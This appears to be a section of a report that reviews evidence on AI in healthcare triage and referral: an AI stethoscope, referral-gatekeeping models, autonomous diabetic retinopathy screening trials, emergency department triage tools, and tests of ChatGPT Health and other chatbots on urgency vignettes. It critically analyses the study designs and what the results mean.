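Clinicians hardly used the stethoscope. The 972 users recorded 12,725 examinations, or about 13 each in a year. The AI practices had 701,933 patients, so fewer than 2% had an examination with it. Even an excellent device could barely have changed the overall rate of new heart failure diagnoses. If the examined patients would otherwise have accounted for 3% of those diagnoses, doubling detection among them would have raised the total by 3%.

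Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that clinicians diagnosed heart failure nearly twice as often, and irregular heart rhythms three times as often, in patients they examined with the stethoscope as in those they did not. Medcalf also reports that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps to appointments and did not connect well with electronic records.

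That comparison is not randomised, because clinicians chose whom to examine. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* reports that the examined patients had symptoms of heart failure. Patients with symptoms such as breathlessness are more likely to have heart failure than healthy patients, whichever stethoscope the GP uses. Stats Chat (2026), a statistics blog, adds that the device would have to do better than a doctor with an ordinary stethoscope.

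Other trials give more reason to think such tools can help. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial, completed in 2021, that randomly assigned 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. Teams with an algorithm that reads ordinary ECGs diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care. In a Nigerian trial described in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of a pregnancy-related heart muscle disease. Maternity clinics where heart scans are scarce probably had more to gain from the device than British GPs did.

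### Authorising a referral

AI can also act after a clinician has written a referral but before a specialist service accepts it. In the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, staff at regulation centres check each referral against a protocol and either authorise it or ask the primary care physician for more information. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Gatekeeping in Referrals to Specialized Care*, Vergara, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make the same choice from the referral's free text.

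They tested it on 1,750 referrals in five specialties, including rheumatology and urology. The reference standard was the decision of two experienced physicians, who reviewed each referral independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The physicians initially agreed on about 80% of referrals, so even the standard involved a good deal of judgement. The results per 1,000 referrals are as follows.

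| | AI model | Human gatekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly authorised | 177 | 293 |
| Wrongly authorised | 134 | 444 |
| Rightly returned for more information | 539 | 229 |
| Needlessly returned | 150 | 34 |
| Correct decisions | 71.6% | 52.2% |

The model made more correct decisions overall than the gatekeepers, but it needlessly returned more than four times as many referrals that were ready to go ahead. Its sensitivity for referrals that deserved authorisation was 54%, against 90% for the gatekeepers, and its specificity was 80%, against 34%. Whether the model is better depends on how much harm comes from delaying a patient who should see a specialist, compared with sending one whose referral is incomplete.

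Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that choice. A rule that returned every referral for more information would have been right 67% of the time, much more often than the gatekeepers and not much less often than the model, but it would have delayed every patient's appointment. When Vergara and colleagues made the model authorise only referrals it scored above 80%, it authorised just 19% of those that deserved it, yet its overall accuracy hardly changed.

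Vergara and colleagues suggest letting the model authorise some referrals immediately and leaving the rest to the gatekeepers. The model could approve 22,000 of the state's 72,000 monthly referrals but, at the accuracy in the study, about 9,500 of those approved would lack necessary information. They call the approach conservative because a mistake leads to an unnecessary appointment instead of a denial of care, although in a full clinic an unnecessary appointment delays another patient.

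This arrangement would save the gatekeepers time, but it would not reduce wrongful authorisations if the gatekeepers kept deciding as they do now. They would still wrongly authorise many of the remaining referrals, and the model would wrongly authorise some that they would have returned. If the model and the gatekeepers made their mistakes independently, wrongful authorisations would rise from 444 to about 490 per 1,000. The number would fall only if the gatekeepers became stricter or the model also returned referrals without their review.

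### Referral letters and patients' own accounts

Lim Fung and colleagues reviewed ten studies of referral-sorting software. An Australian model for ear, nose and throat referrals agreed with human triage only 54% of the time. An Irish model that judged whether requests for scans were justified scored 92%, but on only 75 letters. The reviewers rated four of the ten studies at high risk of bias.

These studies mostly compare the software with earlier human decisions, so they cannot reveal mistakes that staff and software both make. Foley, Hession and colleagues (2026) set out plans for a newer review in *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*. The review will look for under-triage, over-triage and harm to patients, and they expect to finish extracting the data in November 2026.

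A referral letter also contains only what the referring clinician thought to write. PreA, a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini, takes a history directly from the patient before a specialist appointment. It suggests one to three possible diagnoses and proposes tests, then gives the specialist a structured report. Tao and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial of 2,138 patients at two hospitals in western China. *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Basu, 2026) reviews the trial.

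The average consultation time fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1 when patients had used the PreA chatbot. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.7 out of 5 with PreA and 1.7 without it, and patients found communication easier. Results were about the same whether patients used PreA alone or with help from staff.

Basu considers the shorter consultations the most reliable of the main results. The specialists' ratings are less convincing because in the control group they received only the patient's age and sex, so almost any report would have been more useful. The time saved also excludes the time patients spent answering the chatbot's questions. A 4.4-minute consultation was already short, so cutting it further could make care worse.

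Real patients gave PreA histories that specialists found useful, which partly answers Wachter's doubt that AI can gather facts from patients. But Tao and colleagues did not test the accuracy of PreA's diagnoses against a reference standard, or count missed diagnoses or cases of harm. PreA also did not decide who should see a specialist, because patients where it was tested can go straight to a hospital without a referral.

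Its developers also trained a version on real conversations from local primary care. In a simulation, this version offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and failed to suggest necessary tests in 39%, because it had learned the shortcomings of the consultations it copied. A model trained on past referral decisions could likewise reproduce their shortcomings.

### Whether AI advice leads to more referrals

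Advice that helps non-specialists catch more disease may also lead them to refer more healthy people. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six studies of remote consultations, and none showed that AI reduced unnecessary referrals. The evidence is thin, since a single reviewer selected and assessed the studies, and none measured whether clinicians' actual referrals were appropriate.

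One of the six was an experiment with 121 clinicians assessing sore throats for streptococcal infection. AI improved their predictions, but they requested more confirmatory tests for patients whose result was negative. The average testing rate was 0.30 with a familiar clinical score, and 0.45 or 0.51 with AI, depending on how it explained its advice. The researchers made sure the AI was always right, so the extra tests came from clinicians' lack of trust in it.

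AI may recommend more tests and referrals than physicians do. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which language models favoured more investigations and referrals than the treating physicians did, which substantially raised projected costs. It also cites a study in which physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. Ba Srada and colleagues describe a similar difference in virtual urgent care, where AI more often suggested tests and referrals that patients needed, while physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary emergency referrals.

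The way researchers grade AI may encourage excessive recommendations. Bergamaschi and colleagues asked nine primary care physicians to draft plans for 200 written cases, with and without advice from Google's Gemini models. The share of plans that followed guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% with the advice, mainly because the physicians left out fewer recommended steps. Developers who train a system to avoid omissions may get one that recommends too much, unless they also penalise unnecessary steps.

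More recommendations do not always lead to more referrals, because clinicians ignore some of them. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found no clear change in referrals to nutritionists, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. In the 2021 ECG trial, doctors diagnosed more patients with a weakly pumping heart without ordering significantly more heart scans, which suggests they were better at choosing whom to scan. Without a clinician to filter the advice, an autonomous system's excess referrals would go directly into the queue.

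A rise in referrals can be acceptable if enough of the extra patients have cancer. Suppose AI advice leads GPs to make 50 extra urgent referrals. At England's 3% threshold, these would be acceptable if two of the patients had cancer (4%), but not if only one did (2%). To find out which had happened, researchers would have to count the extra referrals and follow those patients to a diagnosis. The Penda researchers combined delayed and missed referrals with other treatment failures, and the TRICORDER team's main results counted diagnoses but not the patients whom GPs referred unnecessarily.

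## Retinal screening in primary care without an eye specialist

The clinicians in the Kenyan and British trials could ignore the AI because they could examine the patient themselves. But many primary care clinicians are not comfortable examining the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Since 2018, American clinics have therefore been able to use software that reads photographs of the retina and decides which people with diabetes need an eye specialist, without a clinician checking the pictures.

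### A disease without early symptoms

Diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, affects about a third of people with diabetes, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and is the leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. The vessels can bleed or leak, and fluid can collect in the part of the retina used for detailed vision (macular oedema). Laser treatment or injections into the eye can prevent much of the loss of sight, but most people notice nothing until the disease is severe. Guidelines therefore recommend regular examinations, usually every year, even for people without symptoms.

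Many people with diabetes miss their eye screenings. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule, and that this had not improved in 15 years. In Denmark, 36% of people with type 2 diabetes did not attend within their recommended interval in 2023, according to *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. An earlier Danish study found that about a quarter had no recorded screening in six years. The examination usually means a separate appointment somewhere else. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) lists barriers that young patients commonly report, including the time the examination takes, the journey, and confusion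 about whether they need it.

### Taking and reading the photographs

IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, allows the examination to take place in the clinic where patients already go for their diabetes. A staff member with a few hours' training photographs each eye twice, and the software checks the focus, colour, exposure and area of retina shown. If the pictures are not good enough, the operator tries again, up to three times. If they are still not good enough, the operator puts in drops to widen the pupils, waits, and tries up to three more times.

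Once the pictures pass the quality check, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into one result for the patient. A positive result means referral to an eye specialist, and a negative one means another test in 12 months. If the pictures never pass, the software gives no diagnosis and the clinic has to arrange another examination.

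A patient with a negative result goes home for a year without anyone having looked at the photographs. (The manufacturer accepts liability for its results by contract.)

### The pivotal trial

Abràmoff and colleagues tested IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites in 2017. They enrolled 900 adults with diabetes who had no known retinopathy and no symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. Existing clinic staff, none of whom had photographed eyes before, operated the system after four hours of training.

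The reference standard was much more demanding than the test. Certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures of each participant's eyes and a scan to measure retinal thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center then graded the pictures without knowing the AI's result. They looked for "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which a patient should see a specialist.

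The researchers set performance goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity in advance, after discussion with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The statistical test, however, used lower minimums.

| | Minimum to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
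| Patients with usable images | none given | none given | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

Measured sensitivity was above its target, but the confidence interval extends below 85%. The trial therefore shows that true sensitivity is above 75%, but not whether it is above 85%.

Among the 819 participants with complete results, the AI flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621. Most of the 25 cases it missed were moderate disease, which calls for closer follow-up more often than immediate treatment. Using both the photographs and the scans, the researchers found sight-threatening disease in 51 participants, four of whom the AI missed.

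Another 33 participants had no usable images, and ten of them had the disease. Accuracy across all patients therefore depends partly on what a clinic does with patients without usable images. If it refers them all, sensitivity is 88% and specificity falls to 86%. If it does nothing about them, sensitivity is 83%.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity in the trial to the stricter reference standard, less experienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found only 33% to 73% of cases, but those studies involved different patients, so they are weak evidence that the AI is better. IDx funded the trial, although an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

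### An examination at the same visit

Wolf and colleagues' randomised trial, ACCESS, tested whether having the system in the clinic gets more people examined. It enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes centre. One group had the AI examination during the visit, while the other received a referral to an eye care provider and a scripted explanation of why it mattered.

All 81 patients in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group within six months. The AI group's rate was partly due to the trial's design, since these patients had agreed to take part and were already in the building, and a busy clinic would miss some. Few patients were unwilling, though, as only six of the 170 who were eligible declined to join the trial.

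The result for follow-up visits is easier to misread, because almost equal numbers of patients in the two groups saw an eye care provider. The AI flagged 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw a provider within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the control group, but that figure is the same 18 visits as a percentage of everyone who had been told to go. The groups differed in which patients went. All 16 in the AI group had a positive result, while none of the 18 in the control group turned out to have eye disease.

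The AI had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9% when compared with a retina specialist's review of its photographs. Those percentages imply that ten of the 25 flagged patients had retinopathy and the other 15 were false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of referrals among young people because retinopathy is less common in that group. The FDA had not authorised the system for people under 22.

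Adults who are overdue for screening may be harder to reach. Digital Watch's *Autonomous AI may improve diabetic eye screening in safety-net clinics* describes a randomised trial at two San Diego County clinics for patients who have not been screened for at least 11 months. The trial measures outcomes, including completed screening, at 90 and 180 days.

### Photographs the software cannot use

Google had tried a similar system in Thailand several years earlier. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of those patients each year, according to Slashdot's *Google's Medical AI Was Super Accurate in a Lab*. Before the AI arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment, and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor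 and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics after the AI arrived.

Some clinics could not darken the room enough for a good photograph, and the software rejected the poor images that resulted. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong in the image. For many, the trip required a day off work or transport they did not have. The strict quality check was meant to prevent missed disease, but it also caused unnecessary referrals. Beede and colleagues also found that nurses varied in how well they could assess the photographs, so the old arrangement had weaknesses too.

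The problem has persisted. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six comparative studies, and the last three rows below come from three of them.

| Setting | Drops to widen the pupils | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal trial, US primary care | When needed (24% of patients) | 3.9% |
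| ACCESS, young people | None | 0% |
| US primary care, 2021 | None | 29.4% |
| US screening programme, 2023 | None | 35.0% |
| Thailand, 2025 | In the later months only | 58.3% |

Young people usually have wide pupils and clear lenses, so they don't need drops to widen their pupils. In adults, skipping the drops saves time but seems to make many pictures unusable. The studies used different software and cameras, so the drops are unlikely to explain all of the variation between them. In the pivotal trial, patients with cataracts needed more attempts at a picture and more often needed drops.

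A quality check can also be too lenient. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) tested an algorithm at a community health centre in Moga, India. Human graders judged the photographs of 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those eyes had cataracts. The AI rejected only four. Its sensitivity for disease that warranted referral was 78.9%, and it detected macular oedema in about nine of the 34 eyes where graders found it. A clinic that judged the system only by how few photographs it rejected would have thought it excellent, and patients with unreadable photographs could have been given an all-clear.

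Other recent figures are better. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports that 93.6% of screenings succeeded in one primary care deployment, and only 1.56% of patients needed drops. AEYE-DS, a competing system, takes one picture per eye with either a desktop or a handheld camera. Both cameras produced usable images for more than 99% of patients, and sensitivity was 92% to 93%, according to company results in Modern Retina's *Results for AI algorithm for autonomous screening detection of diabetic retinopathy*. Clinics with no room for a desktop camera could use a handheld one, but trained staff in a company's study probably take better photographs than a busy nurse.

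### Getting flagged patients to a specialist

Patients with a positive result still have to attend a referral appointment to be treated. In the six studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, between 35.5% and 89.1% of patients referred through an AI pathway attended. In the pooled results, patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend as under the previous arrangement (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low because the size of the effect varied greatly between studies and publication bias was possible. The AI may also not account for the whole increase, since one study added text reminders to the AI pathway and another added scheduling calls. Two of the studies, including ACCESS, compared flagged patients with people who had a routine referral and no result.

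A randomised trial in Rwanda avoided that problem. The AI assessed everyone, and the researchers assigned the patients it flagged either to hear the result at once or to wait three to five days for a human grader. Of those told immediately, 51.5% saw a specialist within a year, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. Faster results seem to help, but nearly half of the patients told immediately still did not attend.

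Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the largest recent study in ordinary American practice, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*. They studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins primary care sites who were referred to the university's eye institute by either a clinician or an AI result. After adjustment for social and clinical differences, AI-screened patients were more likely to attend (*AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access*, The Ophthalmologist, 2026). The study was not randomised, so unmeasured differences could explain some of this.

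### From invitation to specialist

The share of people with the disease who reach a specialist because of screening is

screened × usable image × correctly flagged × attended

Suppose 1,000 people have diabetes and 200 of them have more than mild retinopathy, close to the 19% in the pivotal trial before researchers began seeking out higher-risk patients. If half of the 1,000 attend a specialist examination that misses no cases, it finds 100 of the 200. If all 1,000 took a test with a sensitivity of 87.2%, it would flag 174 of the 200, or 168 after allowing for unusable images.

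The comparison is not yet fair, because the 100 people have already reached a specialist and the 168 have only been referred. The table estimates how many of the 168 would attend, using attendance rates from the studies above.

| | Screened | Usable image | Correctly flagged | Attended | Seen by a specialist, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect examination | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 |
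| AI, everyone flagged attends | 100% | 96.1% | 87.2% | 100% | 168 |
| AI, attendance as in ACCESS | 100% | 96.1% | 87.2% | 64% | 107 |
| AI, attendance as in Rwanda | 100% | 96.1% | 87.2% | 51.5% | 86 |
| AI, images and attendance as in the 2023 US programme | 100% | 65% | 87.2% | 35.5% | 40 |

With good images, the AI finds far more disease, but it gives a better overall result only if at least about 60% of flagged patients attend. In the last row, nobody follows up patients with unusable images. If the clinic referred them too and they attended at the same rate, the total would rise from 40 to about 65.

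The requirement is lower where fewer people have been attending specialist examinations. If only 22% would have had the examination, as in the ACCESS control group, about 26% of flagged patients need to attend. Specialists also miss some disease, which lowers the requirement further.

The AI sends fewer people to specialists than the perfect examination, which takes 500 appointments to find its 100 cases. Among the 1,000, the AI would refer about 278, including 168 correctly flagged, 72 false alarms and 39 without usable images. Atta reports a similar referral rate of 27.2% for the primary care deployment. In a Spanish study, *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Primary Care Real Practice*, primary care doctors who read the photographs themselves referred 34.5% of patients, while 9.6% had a recorded diagnosis of retinopathy. The patients were different, so the gap doesn't show that the AI is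 more selective than the doctors.

About 25 people with the disease would get a negative result. If they return in a year, the AI could flag them then, when the disease may be easier to see. But the same software is likely to repeat some of its mistakes on the same eye, and patients who have had a negative result may feel less need to come back.

### What specialists do with the time

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested the same software in a retina clinic in Rangpur, Bangladesh, where far more patients came than the three specialists could see. On 51 randomly chosen clinic days, eligible patients with a negative AI result went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw one.

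On AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour, 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. The measure includes patients whom the AI handled alone (331 of the 494 who took part on AI days) but counts only the specialists' hours. The specialists themselves saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes per hour with or without the AI. Patients still benefited because others took the places that the 331 had left, and the clinic saw about 59 people a day instead of 50.

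More visits did not lead to more treatment. The clinic scheduled 0.61 treatments for diabetic eye disease per day with the AI and 0.70 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As a precaution for the trial, patients the AI cleared were also advised to book a general eye examination within three months, and the productivity figure excludes those later visits. Several of the researchers, including Abramoff, had ties to the manufacturer or to organisations running the project, though the trial's design was public before it began.

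The savings may be larger for patients than for clinics. Atta reports that AI screening cut the cost per diagnosed case by about 52%, mostly by lowering indirect costs to patients and their carers, such as time and travel. A false alarm or an unusable photograph reduces these savings because the patient then has to make the journey that screening was meant to avoid.

### Why autonomy was workable here

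The software checks only for retinopathy, in people who have no symptoms and no previous diagnosis. Anyone with blurred vision or known retinopathy goes to a specialist instead. This excludes many of the patients for whom a wrong all-clear would be most dangerous, but an all-clear does not rule out other eye diseases. In the pivotal trial, the AI did not flag six of the 11 participants with an enlarged cup (the hollow in the centre of the optic disc), a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. Chest X-rays differ because radiologists check them for many diseases at once.

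The camera also captures nearly all the information the software needs, and staff can retake the picture while the patient is still there. Software that sorts referral letters can't recover an important symptom that the GP left out. Skin photographs can be retaken too, but someone first has to choose which lesion to photograph, and they may miss a melanoma on the patient's back.

Researchers could check every participant for retinal disease, including the healthy ones, because a detailed photograph and a scan do no harm. By contrast, most moles that skin cancer software clears are never biopsied, and cancers missed in mammography can take two years to appear.

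Retinopathy also usually progresses over years, so a yearly test can catch some of what the previous one missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination before anyone considers treatment. Clinicians have much less opportunity to correct a missed melanoma or a missed case of low oxygen in an infant.

The case for using AI depends as much on the care patients would otherwise receive as on the disease. Leigh and colleagues found the largest gains in attendance where clinics had been sending everyone with diabetes for a routine examination that most of them skipped, and smaller gains where human graders already read the photographs. Many Americans with diabetes would otherwise not have their eyes examined. By contrast, a patient in England with an urgent skin cancer referral is already due to see a specialist team within weeks, so software that discharges her has to match the dermatologist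 she would otherwise have seen.

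## Triage of undiagnosed symptoms in emergency departments and online

Someone who reports chest pain to an emergency department or a chatbot could have any of dozens of conditions, whereas retinal software looks for one disease in people who feel well. The first decision is how long the person can safely wait. Under-triage means assigning less urgency than the condition warrants, and over-triage means assigning more. A system can be very good at recognising strokes but poor at recognising dangerous asthma, so its measured overall accuracy depends on which complaints researchers test.

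The system also has to decide with whatever information is available. Triage nurses have three to five minutes to combine a patient's complaint, vital signs and medical history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. They can at least measure a pulse and see that someone is struggling to breathe, whereas a chatbot usually has only what the patient types.

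Researchers also lack a single reference standard for urgency. If they judge it by later outcomes, such as admission to critical care, a patient who recovered because staff treated her quickly may look as if she was never urgent. If they ask experts instead, the experts may accept more than one answer. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, which explains the reference answers in a test of a chatbot, describes a 45-year-old who has had two spells of numbness in one arm, each lasting about 15 minutes. These may be transient ischaemic attacks, brief interruptions of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. An outpatient clinic is reasonable if it can see the patient within 24 hours; otherwise, the patient should go to an emergency department. The right answer therefore depends on local services, which a chatbot cannot check.

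### Decision support for triage nurses

Taylor and colleagues evaluated an assistive tool that advises triage nurses in an emergency department. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, reports that nurses with the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. The faster flow makes the accuracy result more convincing, because nurses could also find more critically ill patients simply by marking more people as urgent, but that would normally slow the department down. The faster flow is weaker evidence about the tool, because other changes, such as extra staff, can also shorten patients' stays.

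*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reported a much larger effect in an Istanbul trial that randomly assigned 18,000 adults to an AI-supported system or to one of two standard methods, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with AI than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47), and the complication rate was 4.4% compared with 10.3%.

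These results are hard to believe. The confidence interval is so narrow that about 150 of the 6,000 patients in the AI group and 370 of the 6,000 in the Manchester group must have died, unless the analysis adjusted the figures. That would mean about 6% of the Manchester group died in the department, an extraordinarily high rate for adults with all kinds of complaints. Triage is also unlikely to prevent more than half of deaths, because it mainly changes the order in which staff see patients. Another hospital would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

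### What a good risk score leaves open

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. It pooled four studies that predicted which adults in emergency departments would deteriorate or need critical care, and found an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.874. This means that, given a random patient who deteriorated and a random patient who did not, the AI would give the first a higher risk score 87.4% of the time. The studies varied a lot, and a new hospital could expect an AUC between 0.80 and 0.92. In four studies with a direct comparison, the AI models' AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of their comparators.

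An AUC describes how well a model ranks patients, but a department also needs a cut-off. The table shows what an AUC of 0.874 could mean for 1,000 visits, assuming that 20 patients are critically ill and that the risk scores of these patients and the rest follow bell curves of equal width.

| Sensitivity chosen | Resulting specificity | Critically ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
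| 80% | 78% | 4 | 214 |
| 90% | 63% | 2 | 360 |
| 95% | 49% | 1 | 500 |

A department with few free beds might find all three unworkable, even though the model ranks patients well. Ashour and El-Banna similarly point out that AUC does not show whether AI is better at the cut-offs clinicians would use. They also found that few studies tested models in new hospitals or reported whether predicted risks matched the real ones.

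The review estimates that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. These figures are modelled from assumed thresholds and rates of illness, not observed in hospitals. If they are right, there would be about one to ten extra false alarms for each additional critical illness found. England's cancer threshold implies a higher ratio, with 32 unnecessary referrals for each cancer found, but a false alarm in an emergency department can take a bed from someone who needs it within minutes.

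Language models can use a patient's written record in addition to measurements. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Brodeur and colleagues, who tested a frontier language model on an emergency physician's reasoning tasks using raw text from health records. Like MIRA's simulated patients, those records contain only what somebody wrote down. Reasoning well about a patient's illness is a different skill from judging how long the patient can wait. In another test, a consumer chatbot recognised the disease but chose the wrong urgency.

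### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets American users connect their medical records. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of its advice on written cases, which were under way within days of the launch. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately. Each case had one version with test results and vital signs and another without them. The researchers presented each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and gender, barriers to care, and a statement intended to anchor the chatbot's judgement.

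The table covers the 480 responses to cases with a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to an emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | not possible |

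The widely repeated finding that ChatGPT Health under-triages about half of emergencies is based on 64 responses to two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* repeated the finding to family doctors. The chatbot under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in five of 32. In a separate set of emergencies with unmistakable signs (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), it sent the patient to an emergency department in all 128 responses.

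Combining the two sets lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the chatbot under-triages real emergencies, because the scenarios did not come from a sample of its users. The test is better evidence of a weakness that Ramaswamy described to Digital Health (*ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*): the chatbot did well in textbook emergencies but struggled in "more nuanced situations".

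In one response to the ketoacidosis case, the chatbot made the correct diagnosis but underestimated the urgency. It told a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes that her results were most consistent with early or mild ketoacidosis, noted that she was alert and keeping fluids down, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This advice gave more weight to her current condition than to how quickly it could get worse.

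All five of the under-triaged ketoacidosis responses came from the version with test results. Without them, the chatbot always recommended emergency care. The extra information had a more useful effect on patients who could safely stay at home, reducing over-triage from 95% to 34%. It seems that reassuring numbers often made the chatbot less cautious, which helped well patients and sometimes harmed sick ones. (The asthma case doesn't fit, since under-triage there was slightly less common with test results.)

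Test results also affected the chatbot's crisis message for people with suicidal thoughts. In one scenario where the patient had identified a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, and in none when it included laboratory values and vital signs. The message never appeared in two other scenarios where the patient had identified a method.

Over-triage is less dangerous for the person asking, but it could affect many more people if most users have minor problems. The over-triaged home-care patients might only make an unnecessary GP appointment, and the table does not show how many would go to an emergency department. The chatbot gave good advice on the report's first example, the changing mole. Of its 32 responses to the dermatology scenario, 31 were correct and one was too urgent.

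The researchers found no clear difference by race or gender, although the results are too uncertain to rule out a large one. The anchoring statement had a clearer effect, raising the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where two neighbouring levels were acceptable.

### Whether the answer format caused the errors

*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) argues that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The test's prompts told the chatbot to use only the information in the message, to choose one letter from A to D, and to answer even if it would normally ask questions first.

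The researchers tested five newer language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own. With exam-style instructions, the models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time. When they removed those instructions and wrote the messages as a patient might, the figure rose to 70.1%. All five models handled ketoacidosis correctly in every trial of this part of the study.

The effect was largest in the asthma case. The researchers gave each model the same clinical facts and had it choose one of four letters 25 times and answer in its own words 25 times.

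| Model | Recommended emergency care, four letters | Recommended emergency care, own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

Format can therefore make a model appear to under-triage even when it would tell a patient to go to hospital. But this comparison uses only one emergency, so a model that sent everybody to hospital would also have scored 25 out of 25.

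The format also does not fully explain ChatGPT Health's result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the original prompts for the asthma case without test results, including the instruction to choose a letter. It recommended emergency care in all 16 variants, whereas ChatGPT Health had under-triaged 15 of them. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must come from the models, how OpenAI set up the product, or chance. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini.

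On the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only seven of the 16 asthma variants and nine of the 16 ketoacidosis variants. Removing the exam instructions improved some models' answers and worsened others'. The reply also has weaknesses. Language models wrote its 17 scenarios and scored the free-text answers, and the researchers could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia.

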